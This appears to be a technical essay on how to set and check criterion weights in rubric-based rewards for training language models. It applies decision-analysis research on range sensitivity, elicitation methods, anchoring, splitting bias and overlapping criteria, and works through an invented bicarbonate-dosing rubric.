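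Judging each criterion separately takes more judge calls as rubrics get longer. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of calls by choosing which criteria to judge. It uses a statistical model from educational testing that treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence of one underlying quality. This works only if meeting any criterion always indicates a better response, so it is unsuitable for criteria that sometimes make a response worse.

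A team that prefers a holistic score can recover some of the lost information by also asking the judge for a separate verdict on each criterion for a sample of responses. The team can then regress the holistic scores on those verdicts and their products, as with expert ratings, to estimate how much each criterion counted and whether the scores reflect the interactions.

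## Tying each weight to a range

Any formula that combines the criteria needs weights, and rubric authors usually choose them by asking how important each criterion is. That question has no definite answer. Most people say that health is more important than money, but few would give up a year's salary to avoid a cold. *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) notes that people easily make such comparisons without asking how much health or money is at stake, and that the decision analyst Ralph Keeney called this kind of neglect "the most common critical mistake".

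"Accuracy is more important than style" has the same problem. It is true if accuracy ranges from a safe dose to a dangerous one and style ranges from concise to slightly wordy. But if the least accurate response only rounds a dose to the nearest 5 mEq and the worst-written one is unreadable, style is more important.

### What a weight measures

In an additive value function, moving a criterion from its worst level to its best, with everything else fixed, adds its weight to the total. So the weight is the value of that improvement, or *swing*, and it has no definite meaning until someone specifies the two levels.

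In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) describe a tenant who values a rent cut from $300 to $280 exactly as much as living 5 miles from work instead of 15. If the rent cut covers a tenth of the rent scale and the 10 miles cover half of the distance scale, rent needs five times the weight of distance for the two changes to add the same amount to the score. If the distance scale ran only from 5 to 15 miles, rent would need ten times the weight of distance, even though the tenant's tastes were the same.

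Weights therefore express value trade-offs, the term *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) uses for how much someone must gain on one objective to make up for a loss on another. The tenant decides how to trade dollars against miles, but the weights also depend on how dollars and miles are scaled.

### Correcting a weight for a new range

If a criterion has weight w and a linear scale that covers a range R, each unit on the scale adds w/R to the total. If the range changes to r, each unit adds w′/r, where w′ is the new weight. The evaluator's opinion of a mile or a dollar hasn't changed, so the two must be equal, which gives

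w′ = w × r/R

The last step is to divide every weight by the new total so that the weights again add up to 1. This changes every weight, including those of criteria whose ranges stayed the same. If a scale isn't linear, the author can replace r/R by taking any two levels that both scales cover and dividing the difference between their scores on the old scale by the difference on the new one.

*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) shows what happens without the correction. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and mileage, performance and style 0.1 each, then compares three cars whose prices differ by at most $200. The numbers in brackets are the scores for each attribute, rescaled so that the best of the three cars gets 10 and the worst gets 0.

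| | Accord | Saturn | Cavalier | Stated weight | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $16,100 (0) | $16,000 (5) | $15,900 (10) | 0.7 | 0.179 |
| Miles per gallon | 26 (10) | 23 (2.5) | 22 (0) | 0.1 | 0.205 |
| Performance | 8 (10) | 5 (0) | 5 (0) | 0.1 | 0.308 |
| Style | 7 (10) | 5 (3.3) | 4 (0) | 0.1 | 0.308 |
| Total, stated weights | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.0 | | |
| Total, corrected weights | 8.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 | | |

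With the stated weights, the Cavalier wins easily because it is $200 cheaper than the Accord, although the Accord is better in every other way. But the buyer chose the price weight of 0.7 while thinking of prices from $12,000 to $20,000. The three cars' prices span only $200 of that $8,000 range, so the weight for price becomes 0.7 × 200/8,000 = 0.0175. The cars span a fifth of the full range for mileage and three tenths for performance and style, so those weights become 0.02, 0.03 and 0.03. Dividing each by their total of 0.0975 gives the corrected weights, which reverse the ranking.

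### Experiments on range sensitivity

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested whether people make this correction in their heads when they choose weights. They had 24 psychology students weight six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a natural gas plant. They told the students to take ranges into account and explained how. The students then repeated the task after one range in each problem had changed. For example, break-ins per year ran from 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 20. The 20 students who followed the instructions gave 40 revised weights. Only 19 of these moved in the right direction, about as many as expected by chance, and only one was correct.

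The required changes were small, typically between 0.01 and 0.05, so random variation in the answers may have hidden some real adjustment. A second experiment required a much larger change. Students learned that the experimenter considered gas mileage twice as important as a car's weight in pounds, given three cars that got 10, 20 and 30 miles per gallon. Then an invention doubled the mileage of all three cars, while their scores for mileage stayed at 0, 50 and 100. Doubling the range should double the weight given to mileage, so mileage should now count four times as much as pounds. Of 34 students, 24 said the weights should not change and five gave the right answer. Another group read that the weights should change, and 14 of its 21 usable answers changed them in the wrong direction.

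Von Nitzsch and Weber developed an index of how far people adjust, in their 1993 paper *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*. It first converts each weight w into w/(1 − w), the ratio of that weight to all the others together. Then

range sensitivity index = (stated new ratio − old ratio) / (correct new ratio − old ratio)

An index of 0 means no adjustment and 1 means the right amount. In the mileage problem the ratio should rise from 2 to 4, so a student who raised it to 3 would have an index of 0.5. Monat reports that the indices of von Nitzsch and Weber's participants ranged from 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34. Participants adjusted too little both when they stated ratios of importance directly and when a regression inferred the weights from their ratings of whole options, though the regression came closer to the right amount.

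How much people adjust their weights to the range depends a lot on how they are asked. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) compared three ways of asking. As Baron describes it, people weighed a range of starting salaries, from $25,000 to $35,000, against a range of vacation days, either 10 to 20 or 5 to 25. In the first method, they stated the importance of each range. In the *swing* method, they said what fraction of the larger improvement the smaller one was worth. In the *trade-off* method, they changed the top salary until the two ranges mattered equally.

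The table uses the index values that Monat gives for Fischer's study. The last column shows what each value would mean for someone who values ten extra vacation days half as much as the $10,000. If every day is worth the same, twenty extra days are worth as much as the $10,000, so the correct entry is 1.00.

| Method | Range sensitivity index | Stated value of 20 days relative to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
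| Direct importance rating | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| Swing weights | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Trade-offs | 0.63 to 0.78 | 0.82 to 0.89 |

Fischer argues that the more a question makes people compare improvements across attributes, the more they take ranges into account. Rating importance directly hardly requires this comparison. The other two methods do require it, but people using them still adjust their weights too little, and the remaining error can affect the result. In Monat's car example, the Cavalier still ranks first, by 5.07 to 4.94, when the weights are adjusted with an index of 0.62.

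Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, extended the comparison to the analytic hierarchy process, in which people judge, for each pair of attributes, how many times more important one is than the other. Lin used a version in which people judge the options before the attributes, hoping they would then have the ranges in mind. The resulting weights, like direct ratios, still responded to range significantly less than swing and trade-off weights did. Lin warns that setting weights and scoring scales separately can make the final ranking arbitrary. Rubric authors set them separately when they label a criterion Essential and leave the judge to decide what counts as meeting it. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, add that weights from different methods mean different things. In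 an additive value function they are rates of exchange between attributes, whereas the hierarchy process treats them as each attribute's contribution to the total.

In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, the students' faulty weights changed which option came first in only three of 40 cases. That is reassuring for someone choosing one apartment, but less so for training, which also depends on the gaps between scores.

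### Plausible ranges and fixed scales

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt offer a more charitable reading of their results. People can rank attributes by importance before they see any options, so perhaps they already have a plausible range in mind for each one. Someone with a rough idea of how many burglaries a neighbourhood can have needn't revise it when the worst apartment on a list has 15 break-ins instead of 20. On this reading, the students' weights were sensible, and the mistake was to combine them with scores scaled to the range on the list.

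This suggests two remedies. The analyst can ask how much people value going from worst to best on each criterion, rather than how important the criterion is. Or the analyst can keep the importance weights and define each scale over the plausible range.

Monat argues for the second remedy. He calls a scale *local* if its ends are the best and worst of the options being compared, and *global* if they come from the evaluator's wider experience or imagination. In his main experiment, 42 students and staff at an American university compared three cars much like those in the table. With global scales and importance weights, all of them ranked the Accord first and the Saturn above the Cavalier. With local scales and swing weights, 98% ranked the Accord first, but 14% put the Cavalier above the Saturn, even though the Saturn cost only $100 more, had better mileage and style, and matched the Cavalier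 on performance. A test with televisions gave a similar result, and one with guitars showed little difference. Most participants also found importance weights easier to give.

The evidence is weaker than those percentages make it look. Monat built the tests around the case where local scales do worst, a heavily weighted attribute on which the options barely differ, and he decided which rankings were correct. His participants also disagreed widely about the global range. The price they considered terrible for a family sedan ran from $22,000 to $60,000, so the same weight on price meant something different for each person. The basic assumption, that people's importance weights refer to the ranges they name when asked, remains untested. Von Nitzsch and Weber found that weights based on an "intuitive range" were no better than others, although Monat objects that they never asked people where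 that range began and ended.

The plausible-range reply also works better for dollars than for abstract scores, because few evaluators know a 10-point clarity scale as well as they know dollars. Baron points out that people who know nothing about a scale reasonably judge a number by its place in the range they see. For example, ten points on an exam mean more if the scores run from 20 to 50 than if they run from 0 to 60.

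A rubric author can combine fixed scales with swing weights without correcting for range twice, though Monat doubts the wisdom of the combination because it seems to do that. If the price scale runs from $12,000 to $20,000 and the buyer states what the whole $8,000 is worth, a $200 saving is worth a fortieth of that. Fixed scales suit training particularly well because the responses keep changing. On a local scale, such as one set by the scores within each group of responses, a criterion's range would shift with every prompt and every update while its weight stayed the same.

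### What a weight means for a yes-or-no criterion

Writers on rubrics generally define weights by importance alone. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), weights reflect "the relative importance of the criteria". *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) classes weights as miscalibrated if the points don't match the relative importance of the prompt's requirements. It treats missing tolerances, such as how far a number may be off, as a separate fault, although the tolerance helps determine what the weight should be. Labels raise the same problem on a larger scale. In one of the datasets Gunjal and colleagues built, 47,584 criteria are labelled Essential, and meeting any of them adds the same weight of 1.0, whether failing it would mean a fatal error or a missing detail.

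The range of a yes-or-no criterion can still be unclear, even though the only possible swing is from unmet to met, because "unmet" can cover very different responses. The dosing criterion in the bicarbonate rubric requires "about 150 mEq" over four hours and gives no tolerance. A judge may fail an answer that recommends 200 mEq, which then scores the same as one that recommends the full 780 mEq or none at all.

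Suppose a physician values four kinds of answer as follows, and the model's answers are distributed as shown:

| Dose in the answer | Physician's value | Share of answers early in training | Share of answers later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 mEq | 10 | 20% | 20% |
| 200 mEq | 8 | 40% | 60% |
| No dose | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 780 mEq | 0 | 20% | 0% |

If only the first answer meets the criterion, the others average 5 early in training. Meeting the criterion then adds an average of 10 − 5 = 5 points, and 5 is the single weight that best fits the physician's values. If a more lenient judge also accepts 200 mEq, answers that meet the criterion average 8.7 and those that don't average 2.0, so the weight should be 6.7, a third higher. The weight rises because the criterion now separates acceptable doses from unacceptable ones instead of good doses from slightly better ones.

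The right weight can change even if the rubric doesn't. The last column shows the answers after training on another criterion, perhaps the pitfall about overcorrection, has lowered the model's recommended dose from 780 mEq to 200. Under the strict threshold, the unmet answers now average 7, so the weight should fall from 5 to 3. The physician would consider the lower dose a very large improvement, but the dosing criterion contributed nothing to it because it gives both doses zero.

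### Moving the threshold

Developers often change thresholds for good reasons. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a rubric for a question about an 82-year-old with an irregular heartbeat who has had several falls. Her family needs to weigh the risk of a stroke against the risk of bleeding from medication to prevent one. Under the original rubric, a response could earn credit just by naming a tool for estimating stroke risk, so the revised rubric checks whether the response applies the tool. Applying the tool helps the family far more than naming it does, so a weight that was right for the old criterion would be too small for the new one.

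Changing the judge's instructions can also change a threshold, even if the rubric's wording and weights stay the same. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instructs its judge to count a criterion as satisfied only if the response meets all of the criterion's requirements. Removing that instruction could change the value of every criterion with more than one requirement.

*Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a scoring change that affected the whole reward for an agent trained to write research reports. The developers first scored each criterion as fully satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). They removed the middle verdict because judges agreed less about it, both with each other and with human experts. Partially satisfying a positive criterion now counts as not satisfying it, while a partial fault under a negative criterion counts as a full one.

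Under the old rule, which had three verdicts, a positive criterion with a weight of 4 earned 2 points for partial success and 4 for full success. Under the new rule, which has two, partial success earns nothing and full success still earns 4. For a fault with a weight of −4, the new rule deducts all 4 points for even a slight fault and no more for a severe one. The change may well have given the developers the clearer signal they wanted, but if the weights were right for three verdicts, they would be right for two only by chance.

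### Writing levels that give a weight a meaning

To give a weight a definite meaning, a rubric author can describe the worst and best levels of a criterion in terms that a judge can check, then add levels in between wherever the evaluator would care about the difference. For the bicarbonate dose, the physician's values lead to four levels:

| Recommended dose for the first four hours | Level value | Points | Points with "no dose" at zero |
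|---|---|---|---|
| Within 20 mEq of 150 | 1.0 | 8.3 | 5.0 |
| Off by 20 to 100 mEq | 0.8 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| None, or less than 50 mEq | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0 |
| More than 250 mEq | 0 | 0 | −3.3 |

The original weight of 5 is reasonable if its author had in mind the change from no dose to the right dose. That change covers only 0.6 of the new range, which extends down to a dangerous dose, so the range correction raises the weight to 5 × 1/0.6 = 8.3. The last column subtracts 3.3 points from every level, which turns the score for a dangerous dose into a penalty but leaves the gaps between responses unchanged. The advantages in GRPO are therefore also unchanged, provided that both versions divide by the same total and negative scores aren't clipped to zero. Adding a penalty for a dangerous dose is thus another way to extend the criterion's range downwards. But if a dangerous dose should cancel the credit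 for everything else, no finite range is enough and the rubric needs a veto.

The range should include the responses the model gives now and those it may give later in training, but not every imaginable response. Monat's example is a price scale for a dozen eggs that runs from nothing to $10 trillion, on which all real prices look the same. In a rubric, a very unlikely worst case would likewise confine ordinary responses to a tiny part of the scale, and the evaluator would have to value a swing from worst to best that nobody will ever see.

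A rubric can keep the value of each level separate from its description. *Autorubric* recommends describing levels by observable behaviour and lets the rubric's author assign each one an explicit value between 0 and 1. In the experiments in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the judges see the level descriptions but not the values. With this setup, a team can change a value without rerunning the judge. Changing a description changes the range or the thresholds, so the rubric's author has to reconsider the weight.

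More levels give the judge more chances to be wrong. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) measured how well three judge models agreed with people, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.76 with two levels and between 0.53 and 0.57 with three, and the paper concludes that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell responses apart. The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because agreeing on one of three labels is harder than agreeing on one of two, and the measure counts confusing "partially met" with "met" as heavily as confusing "not met" with "met". In a reward, confusing "partially met" with "met" changes the score by half the weight, while a wrong yes-or-no verdict changes it by the full weight. Some of the disagreement probably also comes from the vagueness of "partially", which a range of doses avoids.

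Another argument for keeping a middle level is that it can reveal changes that yes-or-no verdicts hide. *Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) treats a yes-or-no verdict as the result of comparing a hidden score with a cutoff. Training could move many of those scores closer to the cutoff or further away without changing a single verdict, so the reward would not change either. Cole constructed 14 such shifts, using scores from models trained on maths and science problems. None could be detected from the yes-or-no verdicts, but with a third grade and 1,024 responses, a statistical test detected them at least 96.5% of the time. However, the test was designed to look for those exact shifts, and Cole did not find a perfectly hidden shift in ordinary training. His statistical model also failed to fit HealthBench, so for a medical rubric the better reason to use a middle level is that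 the evaluator values the responses differently. If a physician considers every unsafe dose equally bad and every safe one equally good, two levels are enough.

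## Eliciting weights and correcting for known biases

Once a criterion has a clear worst and best level, only the evaluator can say how much moving from one to the other is worth. Decision analysts have several methods of eliciting this judgment, and the answers depend partly on the method and partly on how finely the rubric's author has divided the criteria. Even if the answers are sound, the rubric can give too much weight to a quality that several criteria reward.

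### Rating, ranking and comparing in pairs

The simplest method is *direct rating*, in which the evaluator gives each criterion whatever number seems right or divides 100 points among the criteria. Many rubric authors work this way. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts gave each criterion a nonzero whole number from −10 to 10. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) instructs a language model to choose a weight from 1 to 3 based on what happens if a response fails the criterion. A 3 means the response would be completely incorrect, and a 1 means it would miss only an extreme edge case. Defining weights by the effect of failure is close to asking about a swing. But because the scale stops at 3, an error that makes a response completely incorrect can count at most three times as much as a missed extreme edge case.

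In SMART, the simple multi-attribute rating technique, the evaluator ranks the swings, gives the least important one 10 points and works upwards, so a swing worth three times as much gets 30. Dividing each number by the total gives the weights. A shortcut called SMARTER uses only the ranking. With three criteria it always assigns weights of 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, however much the evaluator thinks the criteria differ in importance.

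In the *analytic hierarchy process*, the evaluator gives a ratio of importance for each pair of criteria, usually on a scale from 1 to 9 where 3 means "slightly more important" and 7 means "very strongly more important". Suppose a physician rates the safe dose in the bicarbonate rubric slightly more important (3) than explaining why a partial correction comes first, the explanation slightly more important (3) than interpreting the base deficit, and the dose very strongly more important (7) than interpreting the base deficit. The first two ratings imply that the third should be 3 × 3 = 9, not 7. No weights fit all three ratings, so the method computes a compromise (the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios), with weights of 0.67 for the dose, 0.24 for the explanation and 0.09 for the base deficit.

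The extra comparisons help the author catch careless answers. The more inconsistent the ratios are with each other, the higher the method's *consistency ratio*, and a high value is a reason to ask again. *Not All Criteria Matter* applies this check to rubrics, using a language model to make and revise the comparisons.

### Swing and trade-off weighting on the bicarbonate rubric

In *swing weighting*, the evaluator imagines a response with every criterion at its worst level. They choose the criterion they would most like to move to its best level and give that swing 100 points. They then score the next most valuable swing in proportion, so one worth half as much gets 50, and continue until every criterion has a score.

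The table applies the method to three criteria from the bicarbonate rubric, with the rest of the answer held fixed. The physician's scores are invented. The last column rescales them to add up to 11, as the rubric's weights do.

| Criterion | Worst level | Best level | Rubric weight | Swing score | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dose | No dose | About 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 100 | 6.5 |
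| Partial correction | No reason given | Explains why it comes first | 4 | 50 | 3.2 |
| Base deficit | Not interpreted | Links it to severe acidosis | 2 | 20 | 1.3 |

Under the rubric's weights, an answer that explains the partial correction and interprets the base deficit but omits the dose scores 6 points, and an answer with only the dose scores 5. Under the swing weights, the first answer scores 4.5 and the second scores 6.5. The author can describe both answers to the physician and ask whether the one with only the dose is better. If the physician says no, at least one of the scores is wrong.

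In *trade-off weighting*, the evaluator compares two imagined options that differ on two criteria and adjusts one option until both are equally good. Each comparison gives an equation relating the two criteria's weights, so a rubric with seven criteria needs six such equations, plus the rule that the weights add up to 1. The method assumes that at least one criterion has a continuous scale, such as salary, but most rubric criteria don't have one.

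For yes-or-no criteria, the author can ask the evaluator to adjust a frequency until two outcomes are equally good. Suppose 100 colleagues ask the bicarbonate question and all get the explanation but no dose. How many would have to get only the dose, with the rest getting neither, for the outcome to be just as good? If the physician says 40, the explanation is worth 40% as much as the dose. The swing scores gave 50%. A gap of that size is common, and it is worth asking the physician to reconsider both answers.

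### The numbers people answer with

*On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) reports the largest direct comparison of these methods, an early internet experiment. In it, 407 people, mostly students, each thought of three jobs they might take and chose up to five attributes that mattered to them, such as salary. Each person then weighted the attributes by all five methods. The same job came first under every method for 69% of them, and the full ranking of the three jobs was identical for 56%.

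The weights themselves differed more between methods. In the group that used the usual 1-to-9 scale, the analytic hierarchy process gave the most important attribute 3.8 times the weight of the second most important, on average, while the other four methods gave ratios between 1.4 and 1.6.

Most of that gap seems to come from the scale. Another group used the same phrases with smaller numbers: "slightly more important" meant 1.5 instead of 3, and "very strongly more important" meant 4 instead of 7. Their average ratio was 2.2. People chose the phrases about as often on either scale, which suggests they were choosing words and paying little attention to the numbers. With the smaller numbers, the physician's three verbal judgements about the bicarbonate rubric would give weights of 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16 instead of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

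People also use only some of the available numbers when a method allows any number. In swing weighting, 62% of the participants used only multiples of ten, and almost nobody gave a score below 10. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen suspect that the numbers people give mostly express a ranking. If so, someone who values an attribute at a twentieth of the most important one will probably give it 10 or 20 points out of 100, because 5 seems like an unusual score.

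A published rubric in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* may reflect the same habit. The user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident and asks what could be causing it. A response earns 10 points for listing urgent warning signs and 8 for stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the user already knows. Anyone who compared those two swings directly would be unlikely to value them so similarly.

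The number a method starts from matters too. *Anchoring* is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. SMART starts at 10 and swing weighting at 100. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2022), in *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, had 146 students in Tehran weight four attributes of urban transport by both methods. Among the 108 who named the same most and least important attributes each time, the averages were:

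| | SMART | Swing weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Most important attribute | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Least important attribute | 0.07 | 0.13 |

The most important attribute counts about six times as much as the least important under SMART, but only about three times as much under swing weighting. A person who gives the most important attribute 100 and steps down through 80 and 70 ends up with fairly even weights. If the same person starts by giving the least important attribute 10, they might step up through 20 and 35 to 70, so the top attribute weighs seven times as much as the bottom one.

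Rezaei and colleagues recommend the *best-worst method*, in which people compare the best attribute with all the others and then all the others with the worst, so that the two anchors pull their judgments in opposite directions. The method gave the most important attribute an average weight of 0.56, and they conclude that its weights are less biased. The evidence for this is thin, because nobody knows the participants' true weights and steeper weights aren't necessarily better. An earlier experiment by Rezaei did find that SMART and swing weighting both produced weights that were too flat on a task with known answers. But the best-worst method uses a scale from 1 to 9, much like the one that produced such large ratios in the analytic hierarchy process, so its weights may be too steep instead.

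Anchoring also affects the values people assign to intermediate levels, such as how much credit a dose of 200 mEq deserves. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute Value Theory*, studied a procedure in which people look for the level whose value lies halfway between two others. The analyst's opening suggestion affected the answers of the 320 participants. Offering a second suggestion from the opposite direction reduced the effect, and so did offering none. A rubric author who asks a physician about the 200 mEq answer should avoid opening with "would half credit be fair?"

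Trade-off questions may put too much weight on the most important attribute. In the study that showed how poorly direct ratings respond to ranges, Fischer found that trade-off judgements gave this attribute more weight than direct ratings or swing weights did. This resembles the *prominence effect*, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever matters most. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen did not find that trade-offs reliably produced a wider spread of weights than swing weighting, but about one in eleven of their participants gave a trade-off answer implying that some attribute had no value.

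In a medical rubric, a physician may refuse to give up any safe doses for any number of good explanations. This could be the prominence effect or the physician's considered view. It helps to ask whether the physician would accept one more answer without a dose among 1,000 if the other 999 gained a clear explanation. A physician who says yes has a finite trade-off and should try to state it. One who still says no is describing a veto, which no weight can express.

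### Splitting an objective into more criteria

In 1988 Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported the *splitting bias*, in which people give an objective more total weight if the analyst lists it as several attributes instead of one. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, describes an example with two objectives, one made up of two attributes and the other of four. On average, the objective with four attributes got about half the total weight when people weighted the objectives as wholes, and 0.64 of it when they weighted the six attributes.

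Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, explain splitting bias by a habit of starting from equal weights. People asked to weight four attributes start with a quarter each, then adjust towards their real opinion, but not far enough. An objective with three of the four attributes therefore starts with three quarters of the weight and keeps too much of it. The same habit makes weights too even in general, which is known as *equalising bias*.

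A simple version of this idea is

stated weight = equal share + a × (real weight − equal share)

Here a is the fraction of the necessary adjustment that the person makes. Suppose a is 0.6 and a physician's real weights are 0.70 for safety and 0.30 for explanation. The author first asks the physician to weight safety and explanation as wholes, then divides explanation into three criteria and asks again.

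| | Equal share | Real weight | Stated weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, of two criteria | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Explanation as one criterion | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Safety, of four criteria | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Explanation as three criteria, total | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |

The author sees only the stated weights, but asking twice provides enough information to correct the bias. If r is the real weight of safety, the two answers give 0.62 = 0.50 + a(r − 0.50) and 0.52 = 0.25 + a(r − 0.25). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.10 = 0.25 − 0.25a, so a = 0.6. Substituting this into either equation gives r = 0.70.

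Jacobi and Hobbs also used two sets of weights per person. They asked employees of an electric utility to weight the environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the power system. For one set, people weighted all the attributes on a single list. For the other, *hierarchical* set, they weighted the objectives first, then the attributes within each objective, and the analyst multiplied the two weights. Jacobi and Hobbs's model fitted the pattern of people starting from equal shares and adjusting too little, and they used the model to estimate corrected weights.

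The correction relies on people adjusting by the same fraction each time, but some don't. Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that dividing an attribute can lower its weight as well as raise it. They suggest this happens because people choose numbers mainly to rank the attributes, and the analyst then divides those numbers by a total that changes with the number of attributes listed.

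An invented example shows how one person can produce both results. A pharmacist is weighting criteria for an answer about a new medicine. Her real weights are 0.40 for side effects, 0.32 for how to take it and 0.28 for interactions with other drugs. The author then splits side effects into common ones (0.21) and dangerous ones (0.19). The pharmacist always answers 10, 20 and 40 under SMART, and 100, 90 and 80 under swing weighting. If there is a fourth criterion, her fourth answer is 70 under both methods.

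| Weight given to side effects | Real | SMART | Swing weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one criterion | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| As two criteria, total | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.44 |

Side effects rank first as a single criterion, but when they are split in two, each half ranks below the other two criteria. Under SMART, where the scores climb steeply, the split cuts their combined weight by more than half. Under swing weighting, where the scores are close together, the split raises their combined weight because having two entries matters more than having low ranks.

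Averages can be a poor guide to what any one expert has done. One person included in Pöyhönen's average of 0.64 gave the objective with four attributes a weight of 0.77 when weighting it as a whole and 0.79 when weighting its parts, which is almost the same. An author should ask each expert for weights both ways and correct the weights only of experts whose answers change. Explaining the bias may also help. Pöyhönen reports that people who learned how the methods work showed less of it, though the groups were small and she calls the results preliminary.

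### When several criteria reward the same thing

The splitting bias affects the weights an evaluator states. Double counting happens later, when the program adds them up, and it can happen even if each weight fairly reflects how important its criterion is.

In the bicarbonate rubric, three criteria reward much the same work: applying the formula, showing the calculation step by step, and using the patient's weight and blood values. Writing out 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 meets the first two and part of the third. The three criteria are worth 11 of the 22 positive points, more than twice as many as the criterion for a safe dose, although the rubric labels both the formula and the dose Essential. The calculation makes up half of the reward because the language model that wrote the rubric described it in three ways, not because anyone decided it should.

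The next table shows how two changes to the rubric affect the scores of the no-dose answer and the bare answer, which gives only the formula and the safe dose. The first change keeps the formula criterion at 5 points and drops the other two criteria about the calculation. The second uses the physician's rescaled swing weights for the dose, the explanation and the base deficit.

| Rubric | No-dose answer | Bare answer |
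|---|---|---|
| As published, positive criteria only | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Calculation counted once | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Swing weights | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Both changes | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Neither change alone is enough to rank the answer with the dose first. If an author carefully elicits weights for the dose but doesn't correct the overlap, training will still reward the model for leaving the dose out, as long as it does the arithmetic thoroughly.

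Swing weighting doesn't reveal this kind of overlap. It starts from a response that meets no criteria, so each of the three calculation criteria looks valuable, because meeting it would be the first sign that the response had done any calculation. The author should also ask, for each criterion, how much worse a complete answer would be if it missed only that one. If leaving out the steps makes the answer 1 point worse and leaving out the formula makes it 1 point worse, but leaving out the whole calculation makes it 5 points worse, the criteria overlap and their weights should add up to 5.

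Common advice on writing rubrics makes overlap likely. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) includes instructions to avoid overlapping criteria, but also to split any item that tests for two things. Splitting makes verdicts easier for the judge, but if each part then gets a weight by the usual standards, the original requirement counts for more than before. Requirements that divide easily into checkable parts, such as a calculation, gain the most weight. A rubric writer who splits a criterion worth 5 points should divide those points between the parts.

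Duplicate criteria can reverse a ranking even when all criteria have equal weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* gives an example with two answers about longer hours. One explains both the benefits and the drawbacks, while the other is less informative but makes a recommendation. Three overlapping criteria reward the recommendation, so the less informative answer scores higher.

Developers who generate thousands of rubrics need an automatic way to handle overlapping criteria. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), which has language models write criteria from the viewpoints of several roles, deletes exact duplicates but keeps near-duplicates. It argues that requirements are probably important if several roles independently produce similar ones. That might be true of independent experts, but language models playing different roles are likely to share blind spots and favourite phrases, and a requirement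 can also recur because it is easy to paraphrase. It would be safer to merge near-duplicates and consider how many roles proposed the merged criterion when setting its weight.

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, first have a language model remove redundant criteria and then reduce the weights of those whose verdicts are correlated. They multiply a set of equal weights by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is a table of how the verdicts vary together across responses. If m criteria vary equally and each pair has a correlation of ρ, each one's weight becomes

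1/√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

compared with 1 for a criterion that is uncorrelated with the rest. With GPT-4o as the judge, these weights picked the preferred response in 73.7% of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, against 71.2% for equal weights on the same criteria.

The formula only partly removes double counting. Three nearly identical criteria get a weight of 0.58 each, so together they still count 1.7 times as much as a single criterion. The formula can also discount criteria that deserve full weight. In the earlier example of answers about a drug, it would reduce the weights for side effects and drug interactions by a quarter each because their correlation was 0.8, even though the evaluator valued them separately. Correlation identifies criteria that responses tend to meet together, but someone still has to read those criteria to find out whether they measure the same thing.

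*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out criteria at random during training so that the model can't rely on any particular one. Duplicate criteria make this less effective. If the program drops each criterion with a probability of 0.3, a requirement listed three times disappears completely only 2.7% of the time. The method therefore groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears 30% of the time. But when the group stays in, the requirement still counts three times.

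### Checking the weights before training

Adding up the weights by objective is the quickest check, and it reveals both splitting bias and overlap. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups the 32 criteria in the rubric for the car accident question under four headings, whose weights total 59, 118, 36 and 20 points out of 233. One heading therefore accounts for 51% of the reward and another for only 9%. The list of urgent warning signs has a weight of 10, apparently the rubric's maximum, but that is just 4% of the total. A physician who sees only the individual weights might well approve each one and still be surprised by these shares. Merging the criteria under each heading doesn't solve the problem if the merged item is given the sum of their weights, as it is here.

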